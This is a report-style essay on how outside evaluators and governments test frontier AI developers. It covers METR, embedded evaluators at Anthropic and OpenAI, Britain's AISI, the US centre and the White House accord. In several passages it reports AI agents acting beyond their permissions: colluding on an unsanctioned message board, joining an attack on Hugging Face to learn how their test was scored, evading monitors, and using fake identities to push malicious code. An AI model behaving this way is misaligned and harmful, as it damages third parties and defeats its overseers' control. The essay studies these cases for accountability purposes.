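This equals the true share only if no troubled developer withdraws, or if all the developers have a problem and some of them stay. It falls to zero if every troubled developer withdraws and the others stay. Better testing does not remove the bias, because all 160 published assessments in the example are already accurate. It might even worsen the bias by showing more developers that they have a reason to withdraw.

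If the assessor names every developer that withdraws, the reader sees 10 assessments with a serious problem, 150 without one, and 40 names. Without knowing why those 40 left, the reader can work out that 10 to 50 of the 200 developers, or 5% to 25%, have a serious problem. Under silent exit, the reader would have seen 6.25% and had no reason to suspect that any developers were missing. If the reader also knew that only developers with a serious problem withdraw, they could use the names to work out the true figure of 25% and identify the other 40.

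In practice, some developers would withdraw for innocent reasons, such as the staff time an assessment takes. Suppose 15 of the 150 developers without a serious problem (10%) also withdraw. The assessor then names 55 developers, 40 of which have a serious problem, so a named developer has about a 73% chance of having one, compared with 25% before the withdrawals. Withdrawal is still not proof of a problem, and an assessor that names developers should let them give their reasons.

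Naming the developers that leave would also lead some to stay to avoid suspicion, which would put more bad results on the public record, but others might refuse to join. If the 40 troubled developers in the first version of the example declined their invitations, and the assessor kept the invitations secret, the public would see the same 160 assessments and the same misleading 6.25%. An assessor would therefore need to publish the names of the developers it invited and of those that left. METR had no established process to follow and needed the companies' goodwill, so allowing silent exit may have been a reasonable concession to get a first assessment done. It is harder to justify in later rounds, when companies know what taking part involves.

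Secrecy can also cast doubt on companies that did nothing wrong. METR lists Amazon and the four participants among the companies it has worked with "to pilot frontier risk assessments". This may refer to separate work, and it is not evidence that Amazon withdrew from the joint pilot. With a public list of invitations and withdrawals, readers would not have to guess.

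## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In its joint pilot, METR learned about company practices mainly from written answers that company lawyers had reviewed. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work on their premises. This arrangement is called embedded evaluation if the evaluators have access close to that of the company's own staff, though OpenAI also uses "embedded" for narrower access.

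### The Hugging Face investigation

On August 26, 2026, METR published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, about four weeks after listing what such investigations would need. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers.

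An evaluator with only the finished model could not have discovered this. It might have shown that the model could break into a website, but not how many agents took part, what they told each other or why they joined in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the incident arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it.

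METR could also show readers much of its evidence. Cotra, who favours publishing as much evidence as possible, wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of the report would be "about as good as mine". METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

The circumstances probably helped, since the attack had an outside victim and the public already knew about it, giving OpenAI good reason to let someone explain it. Records of a break-in may also contain fewer commercial secrets than records of how a company trains its models. An evaluator investigating a failure that nobody outside the company had noticed might get less access and less freedom to publish.

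### Promises of access and editorial freedom

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei called this arrangement the key step in verifying any promise to slow down.

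On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly pledged employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one, because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the independence rules for financial auditors.

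The point about authority is hard to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The effect of the social ties is harder to judge. They could make an evaluator more lenient, and METR's published criticism is only partial evidence that they haven't, because nobody can see criticism that an evaluator withholds.

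By October, the companies and the evaluators were negotiating over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, citing two people familiar with the discussions. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. To prevent this, the two sides discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

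Both measures would have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator while a colleague watches, and a field of a few hundred people can't easily supply a separate team for every developer. But the fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

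Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. The wording of Amodei's promise is therefore important, because a company can let evaluators publish their "key findings" freely and still remove the evidence for them.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic supplied the team's six members with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, described their access to internal tools and systems as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's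 own risk assessment team. It added that Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see this material on the public's behalf and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic had also pledged more broadly to work with outside auditors or evaluators when it signed a White House accord on superintelligence.

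The company also said that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criteria fairly well, since it takes no payment from AI companies and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Operational independence is harder for any embedded team, because it works in the company's offices, on its equipment and with its models.

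Anthropic named two other evaluators: SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and Accenture, a large consulting company. Consulting companies normally work for fees and hope for further business, so the financial test matters more for Accenture than for METR. A commercial firm could supply many more staff than a small nonprofit, but readers of its reports would need to know who paid for the work and what else the firm sells to Anthropic.

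According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter in addition to access and independence. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators.

### METR's reports in October and November

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn and a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had far deeper access for the assessment than for its earlier reviews, and Anthropic removed far more from the assessment.

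| METR report | What METR used | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the section on automated research, May 2026 | The risk report and additional private material, including survey questions | Veto | Nothing |
| Review of the section on misalignment, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 5 | Eleven weeks at the company, interviews and internal data | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

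Jurkovic and colleagues described their October 20 review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, and the reviewers saw only what the company had chosen to write in its own report. The process was therefore less open than comparing its redactions with those in November might suggest.

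METR started work on the November assessment before Amodei made the September promises. Between August 12 and October 29, it had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free model usage, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

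METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. This matters for loss of control because a company whose models improve much faster has less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

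The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

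METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress became exactly twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

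Anthropic removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, but an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its lead.

METR made extensive use of its right to tell readers about redactions, putting a notice at the top of the report and including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Still, readers could see what kinds of evidence were missing, which had not always been possible in the joint pilot.

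METR also disclosed two problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The dropped check shows that Anthropic could still narrow the assessment after it had begun, despite METR's deep access. The job offer raises concerns for both sides, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company may assess it leniently, and one who leaves for a rival may take secrets along. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

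### Did deeper access tell the public more?

Readers could check a smaller share of METR's reasoning in the November assessment than in the May review. But the proportion of evidence a company removes is a poor measure of what the public learns. An evaluator who sees 100 documents and can describe 30 may tell readers more than one who sees 10 and can describe them all. Asking what people would have believed without the report is more useful.

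In its August risk report, Anthropic publicly described AI's effect on its research as a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

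The public benefited from METR's account of the difference. Anthropic's statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR could correct the impression this gave only because it had read both versions and Anthropic let it describe how they differed.

However, METR could have made this comparison without spending eleven weeks at Anthropic. It needed only a private document of a kind that Anthropic had already shared for earlier, less extensive reviews. METR had also found the most damaging problem in Anthropic's February report, the miscounted survey answer, without an embedded team. An evaluator can often criticise a company's argument after reading the company's evidence for it.

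METR needed deeper access to form its own view of the question. It could not have learned from the public version of Anthropic's report what the company's researchers thought about AI's contribution, or used that version to rule out faster growth in computation as the cause. In May, METR (2026) had relied partly on the absence of public reports that the model was automating research in any important field. By November, it could base an estimate on evidence from inside the company.

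METR's access also seems to have made its conclusions less reassuring. In its companion review of the risk report, METR raised the possibility that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this view even though Anthropic could redact non-public information. This is better evidence than readers had in May that METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic on an important question.

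The redactions limit what other experts can do with the report. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outside scientists would be most useful in this situation, because they might spot an interpretation that METR and Anthropic had missed. Without the evidence, they can only accept or doubt METR's judgment. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

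News coverage also left out some of the remaining detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim covered only well-specified tasks and had a wide margin of error, and METR was unsure how far the result applied to abilities in the real world.

The autumn reports therefore only partly support the case for deeper access, which gave the public better-informed conclusions but did not reliably give them evidence they could check. How much evidence evaluators can publish seems to depend as much on the subject as on the contract. METR could explain how OpenAI's agents had behaved at Hugging Face in enough detail for readers to form their own views, whereas the best evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research was valuable to competitors. If this pattern holds, evaluators will find it easier to publish evidence about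 agents' misbehaviour than about the training that may have caused it.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI had already let outsiders into the company for one three-week exercise. An employee of METR and another of Redwood Research tried to get harmful behaviour past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. In October, METR reported that the pair had found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to July 21. OpenAI said that it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

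The exercise shows that deep access to one system can produce important evidence quickly. In three weeks, two people showed that agents might have been able to evade their monitors, which bears directly on loss of control. The public still doesn't know how well the repaired system works, and finding out would require another test.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a wider pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, and two that specialise in understanding how AI models work, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation's assessment has its own subject and terms.

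Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and cheating. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will see raw chains of thought, selected unpublished tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI will pay for computing but not for the work. Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

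Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The second restriction is more serious for judging the risk of losing control of AI, because internal models may be the first to show a dangerous new ability or tendency. It resembles the older OpenAI contract terms that treated findings about unreleased models as confidential. Transluce could find a problem in such a model and be unable to warn the public. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with oversight of the company would know. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

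Apollo has more time and a broader task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the systems meant to control them, which bears directly on loss of control. They will also examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

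Apollo's publication terms give more protection than the older OpenAI contracts did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

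The rules on conversations with staff are much tighter. Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to get a formal statement from OpenAI or find the gap in the records itself. Otherwise, Apollo could not report what the engineer had said, though it could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to give a statement and how this limited its conclusions. A company has some reason to want this rule, since employees can be mistaken about systems they don't run, but evaluators often interview staff to learn where the official account is wrong.

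OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to raise a concern discreetly would probably not approach the evaluators.

METR's part of the pilot may fill one of the gaps in its spring assessment, in which it could not ask companies to describe their training in detail. OpenAI said METR would look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR could examine versions of the model from different points in the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records, and would set its own priorities within that run and the agreed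 access. The two organisations had also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, by contrast, will examine the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct its training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weak evidence that independent evaluators are checking the company.

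Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors in the pilot had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what employees tell each other when no evaluator is present. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge.

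OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The evaluators will see material that outsiders have rarely seen, but OpenAI has chosen most of it in advance, and an employee would have more freedom to follow an unexpected lead.

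OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. In its report on the first pilot, Transluce will list what it asked to see and what OpenAI approved or declined.

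## Government testers in Britain and the United States

Governments have more leverage than nonprofits when they ask developers for access. They control contracts, export licences and future legislation, so a developer has reasons to agree even when no law requires it to. Britain and the United States both run testing bodies that get access this way.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It has no legal right to test a model. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI has no regulatory power and that companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. The researchers would therefore have trouble discovering training errors like those OpenAI and Anthropic made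 with chains of thought.

Britain's testers once seemed likely to get legal powers. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* described the institute's testing as coming "ahead of statutory powers". But in October 2025, a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), still called the testing a "voluntary collaboration". By then, it had covered more than 30 models. In August 2026, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the minister was defending the voluntary system but would not rule out a law.

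AISI makes separate arrangements with each company. It lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous abilities and safeguards, and continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That list does not include Meta or xAI.

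These arrangements have given AISI broad access. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026, when Anthropic was withholding the model from the public. It has also tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, studied whether models would sabotage safety research, and attacked frontier companies' internal monitoring systems. The work on monitoring systems is the most directly relevant to loss of control.

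Companies benefit from giving testers access. AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. A developer has less to gain from a tester who wants to examine its training records or question its staff, so it may be less willing to grant that access voluntarily, even though it would provide more revealing evidence about loss of control.

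### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes many results under its own name, including unflattering ones about companies that cooperate with it. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

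AISI shares much of its other research only with certain companies and government agencies. Some results reach the public only through a developer's system card, where the developer decides how much to include. It makes sense to keep a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards secret, but secrecy is harder to justify for a general finding about how well those safeguards or monitors perform. Outsiders often cannot tell whether AISI or the company decided to leave something out.

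AISI has also disclosed problems in its own testing. During 122 test runs between July 25 and 28, 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, according to eWeek, an agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer on a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

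AISI disclosed the incident and in October published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The public learned something about loss of control that it might not have learned from a company. However, the incident gives developers a fair argument for restricting access, because an evaluator with a less restricted model can cause the kind of accident it is testing for.

The larger weakness is that after a bad result, AISI can warn the company and ministers but cannot delay a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The minister answered a similar concern in oral evidence to the UK Parliament by saying that AISI complements existing regulators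 and often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. This may help Ofcom do its job, but it does not give anyone the power to stop a model on AISI's evidence.

### The American centre and its three names

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. That autumn and winter, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer.

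The government later re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), around the time President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

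ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since done both jobs. The centre worked with AISI on an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that July, but in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

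### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that created a second route for government testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives security agencies and the Treasury the leading role. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST.

The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can prepare their defences early.

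Thirty days compares well with the few days or weeks that METR and Apollo Research have usually had. But the order's scope is narrow. It covers models based on their cyber abilities, so it could miss an AI system that is not an outstanding hacker but could escape its developer's control through deception. It also offers access to models but does not mention incident records, training data or staff.

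It gives the public even less. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements cover the companies' models. A critic argued in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* that classifying the details was "egregious", partly because most employees of AI companies lack the security clearance to learn how the system works.

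### Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the version for general use, three days earlier. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that the government cited national security and that the two sides disagreed about a possible way around the model's safeguards. The measure removed the models from public use altogether until July 1, although the Brennan Center (2026) described it as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

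On June 26, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company also said that government vetting of early users should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

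### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare, that the arrangement is a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had made the argument at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the think tank. A licensing authority decides what standards a product must meet, who may have it early and when it may go on sale. Conner thinks the administration now does all three for frontier models without explicit authority from Congress, and that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

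People with quite different politics agree. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system "de facto involuntary licensing". Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute worried in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic".

On the contrary reading, a developer can still refuse. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. One Just Security article adds that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) criticised the order for building the structure of a workable system without making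 it mandatory.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about law and the other about practice. The order created no legal licence, but OpenAI held back a product because the government asked, two weeks after the government had shown its power by acting against a competitor, Anthropic. Conner's argument is therefore strong for GPT-5.6, but weaker as a description of the voluntary framework, which the administration finished only in August. The action against Anthropic also concerned a model already on sale, and might have had more to do with the administration's long dispute with the company, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested. It does not establish that the government would punish a developer who simply refused a test.

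A formal licence might have been better for outside evaluation. A licensing law can set published criteria, require reasons for decisions and allow appeals to a court. The June decisions gave the public none of these, and the government used its leverage to control who could use the models rather than to show anyone evidence of their safety.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finalised the voluntary framework in early August but declined to release it. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official said the companies understood what the framework required: "These people are not 12-year-olds." In early November, The Information reported that the administration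 was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Classifying a test of hacking ability makes sense because its contents might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons do not apply to basic rules such as which models the framework covers and what happens to the results. Conner's open questions include whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could have less to test, and the British public might never learn why.

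Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration accepting the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election but rejecting the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but outsiders could not check without the rules or a list of partners.

### The White House accord

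On September 29, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

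1. Internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure problems are fixed.

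The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord allows that laws might eventually codify these measures, but it creates no legal requirement now. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start".

The third layer improves on a system in which developers could treat outside evaluation as optional. It covers training as well as finished models, so it covers more of the risk of loss of control than the June order does. But the evaluator's findings go to the company's own board, and the commitments that Mascellino describes do not specify who picks the evaluator, what it may see or what it may publish. OpenAI could therefore present its narrow pilot with four organisations as fulfilling the accord. The administration has not said how it will monitor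 compliance.

Companies that want to please the White House may also consider its opinion when they choose an evaluator. Curi reported that some White House officials think existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Conflicts of interest are a legitimate concern, but an administration could also use that concern to steer companies away from an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

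### Who the government testers answer to

Government testers do not have to depend on developers for money, and they can require their staff to give up financial interests in those companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. But government testers depend on politicians, who may want to promote the industry, protect one company or hurt another.

In the United States this dependence has grown. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials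 told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, which it badly needs. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but the centre no longer publishes, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing. The informal reporting line also makes it unclear who would be responsible if a result were suppressed.

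AISI looks healthier by comparison, mostly because it still publishes, but Parliament has had difficulty questioning it. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members would be away. This may just have been bad scheduling. But AISI has no statute of its own guaranteeing its freedom to publish, so a future minister who wanted it to publish less would not need to change the law.

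## Platform data given by permission, and taken back

When online platforms shared data at their own discretion, researchers faced three problems. Companies withdrew access that researchers had built their work on. Some of the data they supplied was wrong or incomplete. Even when the data were good, the companies influenced which questions researchers could ask. These problems need different remedies. A promise of permanent access, for example, would not have corrected an error in the data.

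### Social Science One and the missing users

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. On April 4, Facebook (now Meta) restricted the interface that let software collect data from its public Pages. According to *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter* (2018), this ended researchers' access to what little public data Facebook had offered.

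The same month, Facebook (2018) announced the scheme that became Social Science One. A commission of academics would identify the most important questions about social media and elections, and Facebook would help selected researchers get data to answer them.

The main dataset took almost two years to arrive. The scheme's co-chairs, King and Persily, said the legal, privacy and partnership arrangements had been hard to settle. The data researchers received in February 2020 contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, according to Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. The numbers summarised, for instance, how many people of different ages and political leanings had viewed or clicked on each link.

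In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American figures left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that these people made up about half of its US users. One researcher had to publish an addendum (Allen, 2021) to a paper only a few weeks old. Others said they had lost months of work, and one warned that doctoral degrees were at risk, according to the technology site Input.

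An omission like this can distort results badly. Suppose politically engaged users got 6% of their links from unreliable sites and everyone else got 2%. If the two groups were equally large and active, the true figure would be 4%, but the dataset would show 6%.

An error in that direction would make Facebook look worse than it was, which fits the company's explanation that the cause was technical. But Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, not Facebook, found the mistake by comparing the researchers' data with a report that Facebook had published on its top posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Without that report, researchers might still be using the flawed figures.

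### Disabled accounts, new prices and a closed tool

The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, tried to avoid depending on Facebook for data. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook and sent them to the researchers. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of several people involved, including the researchers Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. This also cut them off from Facebook's archive of advertisements and from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for following how public posts spread.

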